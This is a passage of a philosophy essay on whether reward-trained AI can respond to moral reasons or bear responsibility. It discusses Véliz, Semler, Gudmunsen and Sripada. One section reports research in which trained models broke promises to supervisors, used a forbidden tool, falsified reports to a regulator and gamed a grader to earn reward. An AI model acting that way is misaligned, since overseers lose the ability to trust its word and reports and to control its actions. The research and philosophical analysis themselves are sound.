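Suppose a moral zombie is standing on a woman's foot. She tells the zombie that this hurts and asks it to stop, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain and does not know what she is talking about. Véliz holds that a being without feelings can at most have a list of "values", each with a numerical weight.

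Semler argues that it doesn't matter how an agent gets moral information. She points out that humans can't imagine what it is like to be a suffering octopus but can understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer. A man can understand the moral importance of what women face at work without having faced it himself. A zombie that had injured somebody could explain why that was wrong and offer to compensate the victim.

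Véliz accepts that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve a woman's labour pain. But she thinks one needs some experience of pleasure and pain to understand anyone else's. Semler replies that defenders of this view need to explain why such a small amount of experience should make so much difference. She concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her own claim is partly speculative.

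Semler's principle was meant to show that consciousness isn't necessary, but a defender of the parity reply can extend it to training. If a system has learned that the heater could burn the customer, it shouldn't matter whether it learned this from reward, text or an accident. The extension works for what a system knows but less well for how much weight it gives that knowledge, since many people with psychopathy seem to know that an act is wrong without caring much.

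Véliz's case is strongest on motivation. Following David Hume, she holds that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally and that some feeling is necessary. Semler answers that a desire is a state that works with beliefs to produce action, whether or not it feels like anything, so an unfeeling agent could desire that other people do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than a person, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. Evidence from psychopathy can't settle this dispute. People with psychopathy feel pleasure and pain, so they show at most that sentience is not enough for concern, and Véliz claims only that it is necessary.

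Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. One is that a machine can't replicate human moral judgment, because no list of rules captures morality. This objection is stronger against systems that follow hand-written rules than against systems that learn from examples. Semler adds that it is an objection to a way of programming machines, and that it gives no reason to think consciousness is what machines are missing.

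Their other objection applies even to a machine that always decides correctly. Suppose a weapon holds its fire whenever a soldier surrenders. A decent human would hold fire because the soldier is no longer a threat and his life matters. Purves and colleagues argue that the machine could not be acting for that reason, even if its decisions matched a good person's. They can point out that people care about motives as well as results, and would think less of a soldier who spared prisoners only to win a medal.

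But that soldier, like the donor who gives only to look good, would act differently if he had nothing to gain. If the machine's decisions changed with the moral facts in every possible situation, and with nothing else, no hidden reward could explain them. The remaining question would be whether the machine had real beliefs and desires. On Semler's account, an agent that believes helping a stranger is right, and desires to do what is right, acts for a moral reason when it helps.

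None of these critics objects to reward as such. For example, a machine that had feelings would overcome Véliz's main obstacle even if it had been trained by reward. Their arguments are compatible with the weak form of the reply, but if they are right, the weak form removes only one of several obstacles. The possible difference in sentience also counts against the strong form, because a scolding hurts a child, but a model may feel nothing when a low score changes its weights.

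### Habits and skills

On one account, reward learning brings a machine closer to human agency. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish the dispositions of objects from the abilities of agents. A glass is fragile because of its structure and does nothing to become so. A pianist becomes good by practising and adjusting to feedback, and has to keep practising to stay good. A traditional chess program is like the glass, because it will keep losing to an opponent who repeats a winning strategy. Reinforcement-learning systems change what they do in response to feedback, so they can have something like a pianist's abilities.

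Kasirzadeh and McGeer follow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in distinguishing two kinds of ability, habits and skills. Each performance of a habit copies the last one, while a skilled performer learns from each performance and adjusts to new conditions. They count moral reasoning as a skill and describe four ways in which artificial abilities differ from human ones.

- People learn in varied surroundings from teachers who anticipate beginners' mistakes. Simpler artificial systems learn from fixed data, and it can be hard to tell which features they have picked up.
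- Human abilities fade without practice, while a trained system's abilities stay much the same.
- People fail when they are tired or distracted. Artificial systems may fail after a small change in conditions that would not bother a person.
- A competent driver soon adapts to driving on the other side of the road. Artificial systems often need more training, though advanced ones are catching up.

The "no" bias illustrates the first and third differences. The second difference affects moral learning in a way that Kasirzadeh and McGeer do not discuss. A person who discovers that a joke hurt a friend can remember it for life, whereas a language model that has finished training can take a correction within a conversation, but its weights usually stay the same afterwards.

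These differences are serious evidence against the strong form, but Kasirzadeh and McGeer don't treat them as evidence against the weak one. They leave open whether advanced systems will respond to reasons, and find it plausible that complex sensitivity and real responsiveness differ only in degree. They also ask whether corrective feedback could make a machine sensitive to moral reasons, as it produces other skills, or whether human feelings play an irreplaceable part. They challenge defenders of the parity reply to show that training has produced a skill and not just a large collection of habits.

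### Concern for others and a developer's reward

A child who hurts someone receives a signal that no adult has to provide. To see why this matters, suppose that a child's reward depends on other people's approval and on the victim's distress, and let *w* be how much that distress bothers her:

child's reward = approval − *w* × distress

A girl's friends approve of teasing a new boy. Their approval is worth 0.5 to her, and the teasing causes him distress of 0.8. If the weight *w* she gives his distress is 1, her reward is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so she learns not to tease him. If *w* is 0.2, her reward is 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34, and she learns to tease. In the simplest kind of chatbot training, the reward is the rater's score alone. If raters approve of something cruel, the reward has no separate term for harm to offset their approval.

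In *Morality first?*, Sharadin (2024) first compares training AI to raising children, but then notes that human feedback produces a system that "is capable of being taught whatever we want it to think about morality". He compares such a system to a machine that can acquire any opinion about how much things weigh, rather than one that can weigh them. Reward training has indeed pushed one copy of a model towards utilitarian reasoning and another towards deontological.

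*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points to a related difference. People's moral decisions affect their own lives, but a language model's decisions do not affect the model in the same way. For example, a child who bullies others may lose her friends, while a chatbot does not have to live with someone who followed its cruel advice.

A defender of the parity reply has two answers. The first is that reward is only part of what a language model learns from. Its training text also contains many people's descriptions of being hurt, most of them not written by developers. If the model draws on these descriptions, it has information about harm that is partly independent of its raters. But the models that learned to cheat suggest that reward can still determine how much weight that information gets.

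Second, nobody chose the child's built-in signals for their moral accuracy either. Railton acknowledges that as infants become more socially sophisticated, they increasingly favour people they see as members of their own group. If *w* is high for the child's friends and low for strangers, her concern will mislead her. Developers could in principle build a reward that counts everyone's distress equally, which would be fairer than the signal many children learn from.

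This second answer shows that a developer's reward need not be worse than human concern, but not that the two are alike. The child's aversion to the boy's distress continues to correct her after the adults have left, whereas a reward function stops operating when training ends. The comparison holds only if training has left the finished model with a concern of its own that corrects it in the same way.

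### Does it matter where a disposition came from?

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a disagreement between philosophers who think machines could in principle be moral agents and those who think present machines are not moral agents. Both sides assume that moral agency depends on which properties a system has. On that assumption, two agents with the same current properties deserve the same verdict, whatever their histories.

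A story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, retold in Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), challenges this assumption. Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work. Her colleague Beth has many other interests, and their dean wants her to be more like Ann. He hires scientists who secretly replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully approves of her life. She responds to the same reasons as Ann, yet many people feel that she isn't acting freely.

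Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility can explain this reaction. On their account, the mechanism that produces an act must respond to reasons and also be the agent's own. Agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They must see themselves as the source of what they do, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for it, and base this view of themselves on appropriate evidence. Children come to see themselves in this way partly because adults praise and blame them. Social reward and punishment can therefore help a person own her dispositions, whereas the scientists bypassed Beth altogether.

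A chatbot could learn to say that it takes responsibility for its mistakes because raters liked to hear it. That would not satisfy the last condition, because the model would have said so whatever the evidence. Keshet makes the stronger claim that language models cannot own what they say. A person who makes a promise can later recognise that she has broken it, but he argues that a model has no unified point of view from which to commit itself. He is right that choosing words at random from a probability distribution isn't the same as making a commitment, but this doesn't rule out a commitment elsewhere in the system, for instance in a stable policy that shapes those probabilities and corrects departures from it.

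An AI system also differs from Beth in that training may not have replaced any values it already had. Gudmunsen compares Beth with another of Mele's characters, Ernie. A goddess called Diana assembles the fertilised egg from which Ernie grows, knowing exactly what he will do thirty years later. Fischer thinks that agents like Ernie can own their mechanisms because they have never had any others. A language model that had no values before its reward training would resemble Ernie. It would be more like Beth if training on text had already given it values and reward training then overrode them.

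Gudmunsen disagrees with Fischer about Ernie. He proposes that an agent does not act autonomously if the causal source of the action is something another agent did. The causal source is the factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to the action. He adapts this from the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. When you travel home, the causal source is usually your own decision, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. The causal source of Ernie's actions is what Diana did.

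The obvious objection is another parity argument. People also owe their characters to genes and upbringing, so a condition that excludes designed machines should exclude people too. Gudmunsen replies that parents are seldom the causal source of most of what their grown children do, because chance, evolved desires such as the taste for sugar and salt, and the children's own reasoning intervene. A child whom a cult indoctrinates from birth may fail the condition. An ordinary machine fails it because nothing comparable intervenes between its designers and its behaviour. He thinks artificial evolution could change that, but the usual methods of machine learning do not.

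Gudmunsen's condition applies even to effects that designers never intended, so a chatbot's accidental "no" bias would still count as their doing. Oddly, it also implies that Beth would be autonomous if a freak electrical field, and not a dean, had given her the same new values, because no other agent would be the source. Gudmunsen accepts this, but Fischer finds it unclear why an agent's involvement should make such a difference. The condition is more convincing as an account of when one agent is under another's control than of what an agent can understand or do.

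The objection to reward-trained AI concerns what a system can respond to, and Gudmunsen argues that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons. He denies only that it would be autonomous, and so responsible. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument about history and still accept the weak form of the parity reply. The heater system might decline because the customer could get burned, even if its developers deserved all the credit.

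### Why a shared origin settles so little

Kasirzadeh and McGeer note that engineers can copy a trained system instead of training another. The copy behaves exactly like the original, although nobody ever rewarded it. If a history of reward by itself prevented the original from responding to moral reasons, the copy would not have this problem. That is absurd, so the capacity to respond to moral reasons depends on the state that training produced.

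Models with the same training history can also have different capacities. In the hot car example, raters gave the same scores to a model that had learned to protect the dog and one that had learned to say "no". Similarly, two pupils can earn the same marks from the same teacher, one by learning to multiply and the other by memorising the answers.

The same point follows from the rule for updating on evidence. Let *H* be the fact that a system has a history of reward and *R* the hypothesis that it responds to moral reasons:

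odds of *R* given *H* = [*P*(*H* | *R*) / *P*(*H* | not *R*)] × prior odds of *R*

If developers used reward to train every system under comparison, both probabilities in the brackets are 1 and the odds don't change. A chatbot's reward training is then no evidence for or against its being one of the systems that respond to reasons, if there are any.

The details of a learning history are more informative than the fact that it involved reward. One such detail is whether a chatbot's raters ever saw questions where "yes" was the safe answer. Likewise, a judge who has only met one group of defendants may have learned something about that group instead of about guilt. We can find out by looking at how she decides when the defendants change.

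## The argument that reward learning would excuse humans and AI alike

According to the parity reply, people prove that a learner shaped by reward can turn out well. The same comparison could instead lower our opinion of people. Sripada argues that no agent built on reinforcement learning can be truly responsible for what it does (*Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, talk at *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, UMass Amherst, May 2026). By "responsible" he means that praising, blaming or punishing the agent for the act is appropriate. If humans are such agents, parity holds because neither humans nor reward-trained machines deserve praise or blame.

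### An agent that wants cheese

Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that a left-hand corridor leads to cheese 90% of the time and a right-hand corridor 10% of the time, and that each leads to grapes otherwise. Once the agent has learned this, going left has a value of 9 and going right a value of 1. It might still go right by a slip, or because it wrongly thinks the cheese is there. But if it acts knowingly (with accurate values) and competently (without error), it can only go left.

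If cheese stands for bad acts and grapes for good ones, the agent can't knowingly and competently choose the good acts, and Sripada argues that it can't learn to want them either. A machine-learning algorithm has an objective, which sets what counts as success, and parameters, which learning adjusts to meet that objective. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the objective. Learning can correct the agent's beliefs about where the cheese is, but it has no standard by which wanting cheese could be a mistake.

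The whole argument runs as follows.

1. Designers or biology fix an agent's reward function in advance.
2. An agent that acts knowingly and competently can choose only what that function favours.
3. The agent cannot revise the function through the learning that the function guides.
4. So an agent with a bad reward function cannot knowingly and competently act well, and cannot learn to want to.
5. So it is not truly responsible for its bad acts.

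Two older arguments reach similar conclusions from different premises. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument assumes determinism. If the distant past and the laws of nature together imply that you will do something, and you control neither, you are not responsible for doing it. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument assumes that you are responsible for acting on a desire only if you are responsible for having it. Sripada wants to avoid both assumptions by arguing that a specific part of the agent undermines responsibility.

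His argument covers only wrongs that an agent commits knowingly and competently, but people with decent aims also do wrong through confusion and weakness. Sripada (2025), in *It Is Impossible to Be Morally Responsible for Irrationality*, argues that nobody is responsible for acting against their own aims, because such acts always involve serious ignorance that is not the person's fault. If both arguments work, there is very little we can blame anyone for.

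Sripada thinks it plausible that humans are reinforcement learners, though he calls this an open empirical question. Researchers have built reinforcement-learning models of how people make choices, direct their attention and deliberate. But the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv consider the possibility that the brain does not represent value on a single common scale. If that is the case, the argument might excuse machines without reducing people's responsibility.

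### Ways to free the agent

One objection is that a toy maze is too simple, and that the agent should instead have a vast world in which it plans and deliberates. Sripada answers that the agent would still be deliberating about how to get cheese. Adding randomness doesn't give the agent more control over what it wants either. If it turns right one time in ten, it is only less predictable. Keshet makes the same point about language models, arguing that randomness adds indeterminacy without adding authorship.

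If the agent learned its reward function, it would still need a higher-order reward function, fixed in advance, to choose among the candidates. If it learned that function too, it would need another fixed one above it.

A more promising response gives the agent an abstract goal, such as "do whatever morality requires". Suppose the agent starts with the principle that it may deceive others for its own benefit. It asks whether it could rationally will everyone to follow this principle, finds that it couldn't, and gives the principle up. Sripada replies that an agent with the goal "do whatever your selfish interests require" could go through the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion, but would not be moved to act on it.

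This reply works for the selfish agent, but anyone who makes it also concedes that an agent with a fixed goal of doing what morality requires could revise every specific moral principle it holds. A fixed reward function therefore allows a great deal of moral learning, provided it is the right one.

The last response compares reward functions with the starting beliefs of a Bayesian learner. Two people who start with different probabilities will converge as evidence accumulates, unless one of them began with a probability of 0 or 1, so perhaps agents with different aims could also converge through experience. Sripada thinks the comparison matches the wrong parts. The reward function corresponds to the learner's goal of accuracy, which stays fixed while its beliefs change. Those beliefs correspond to an agent's learned values.

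A standard measure of accuracy, the Brier score, shows why. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster gives it a probability *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

If an event's probability *p* is 0.7, the expected penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when the forecast *q* is also 0.7. A forecaster who wanted the highest penalty would forecast 0, which brings an expected penalty of 0.7. More evidence about *p* would only help her choose the least accurate forecast. Bayesian learners converge on the truth because they already share the aim of accuracy.

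### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Step 2 assumes that a competent agent pursues whatever its reward function favours. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that training generally produces such agents. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processes that led the robot to do so. The robot may later work out what the button does, but nothing has trained it to want the button pressed. If it has come to care about clearing up trash, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

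Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that the theorems' conditions don't hold in practice, since a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Selecting agents for something also doesn't make them want it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their goal.

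An agent can learn something other than what earned it reward. In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right. If the coin is elsewhere, such an agent can run skillfully past it. Sripada could say that the agent acts on inaccurate values, but it isn't mistaken about what it is trying to do.

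He could also restate the argument in terms of the aims that training produced, since no agent can competently act against all of its own aims. But those aims are stored in the parameters, which further learning can change, so step 3 would no longer apply. He would then have to say that the agent is not responsible because it did not control the process that formed its aims, which is very close to the Strawson argument he hoped to do without.

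Turner's argument is limited to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly. An agent that plans by searching for the act with the highest predicted reward does pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's argument that a broad range of algorithms treat reward as the target. Turner also left open what happens when a language model learns from text before its reward training. Such a model already has the concepts of a reward and a grader, so reward training can strengthen reasoning about them.

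Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

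| Version of the model | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. The late version kept or broke its word largely according to what it believed would earn reward, as the original objection to reward-trained AI predicts.

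It does not quite make the model a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise also finished the task. In a transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues picked it as a striking example, so it may not be typical. They also stress that a model may follow the grader in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat, and that it may seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Step 2 is therefore true of some trained systems in some settings, and more reward training can make it truer, but it doesn't follow from the nature of reinforcement learning.

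### Can people change what rewards them?

People come to enjoy things that no gene could have specified. Sripada's example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan innately likes athletic display and the company of his father and friends. Through these he becomes attached to the team, and its wins become rewarding. Sripada uses "prespecified reward function" as shorthand for the innate basis of such attachments.

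This makes the human version of step 4 less bleak. The same innate need for company might attach one teenager to a gang and another to a volunteer ambulance crew, and the first might change if he met the second. Someone with bad attachments can therefore come to want better things. Sripada can still say that the teenager's innate likings and surroundings caused the change, and that he chose neither. That may be a reason not to give him credit for the change, but he would still want better things than he did before.

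Another possibility is that reaching a goal is itself the reward. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss theories in which animals compare their present internal state with a desired one. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, considers a version in which the goals can be as sophisticated as doing the morally right thing, and objects that it leads to a regress. Acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like learning, but learning needs a target, and the goal was supposed to provide that target.

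In de Font-Reaulx's own theory, reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value, a quantity that the mind represents and tries to maximise. He compares them to light on the retina, which is evidence of an object's distance, although we see the object, not the retina. The theory explains how someone can want a donut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without taking a bite.

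If this is right, evidence can correct what a person finds valuable as well as how she pursues it, which is a reason to reconsider the comparison with Bayesian learning. But basic value never changes, so Sripada can still ask who fixed it. The learner also needs signals that are not systematically misleading. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone whose basic value depends on healthy eating, but whose signals respond to sugar, never learns what is good for her. Similarly, if kindness has a high basic value, a person who barely registers other people's distress might never discover that.

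### Would a compatibilist accept the conclusion?

Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Many tie responsibility to reasons-responsiveness, and they have good grounds to resist step 5.

Suppose a trader's reward is the money he makes minus 0.2 times the distress he causes. He cheats a customer out of 5 and causes distress of 10, so his reward is 5 − 2 = 3. With that reward function and those stakes, he could not knowingly and competently have been honest. But he would have been honest if the distress had been greater than 25. He recognises harm as a reason and reacts to it when there is enough of it, and Fischer and Ravizza require no more reactivity than that. *Against Coercion* likewise holds that an agent can be weakly responsive to reasons without always doing what is best. Fischer and Ravizza would hold the trader responsible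 if he also met their condition that the mechanism be his own. Most people would agree that caring too little about a customer is no excuse for cheating her.

Sripada's case is stronger if the trader gives the customer's distress no weight at all. He is then like Tony. Fischer and Ravizza hold Tony responsible, and Todd and Tognazzini think they are wrong to do so. Compatibilists can therefore disagree about an agent with a complete blind spot and still reject Sripada's conclusion about everyone else.

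The conclusion also applies to good agents, where it is much less intuitive. A woman who cares so much about honesty that she could never bring herself to cheat a customer seems to deserve more credit for her honesty, not less. Sripada's own "deep self" theory of responsibility, published in 2015, suggests an explanation. On theories of this kind, people are responsible for acts that express what they most fundamentally care about. In the talk, the reward function establishes what an agent seeks for its own sake, so on such a theory the agent is responsible for acts that come from that function.

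### Sensitivity without responsibility

Even if Sripada is right, his conclusion is about who deserves praise and blame, and an agent might have moral sensitivity without being responsible for anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out, young children can cause an outcome without meeting the requirements for being responsible for it. Yet a toddler who leaves her toys to fetch a stranger's pen has noticed that somebody needs help and has responded.

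Gudmunsen allows for the same combination in machines. So does *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, which holds that a robot might have every capacity moral agency requires and still not be responsible, because its history would deprive it of autonomy. Likewise, the heater system could respond to the risk of a burn without deserving any credit.

The contents of the reward function do affect sensitivity, though. If the function gives no weight to anyone's distress, directly or through an attachment, a competent agent that maximises it may predict the burn accurately but count it against sending the letter only where the burn affects something else the agent wants. If the function does give distress some weight, the agent can respond to the burn as a reason, even if somebody else chose the weight. So Sripada's argument cannot show that humans fail to respond to moral reasons.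 The experiment in which the shocks stopped is evidence of what people were responding to, whether or not they deserved praise for it.

Responsibility matters more when something goes wrong. Keshet concludes that people and institutions, including a model's designers and users, must answer for what the model does. But if people are reinforcement learners and Sripada is right, none of them is truly responsible either.
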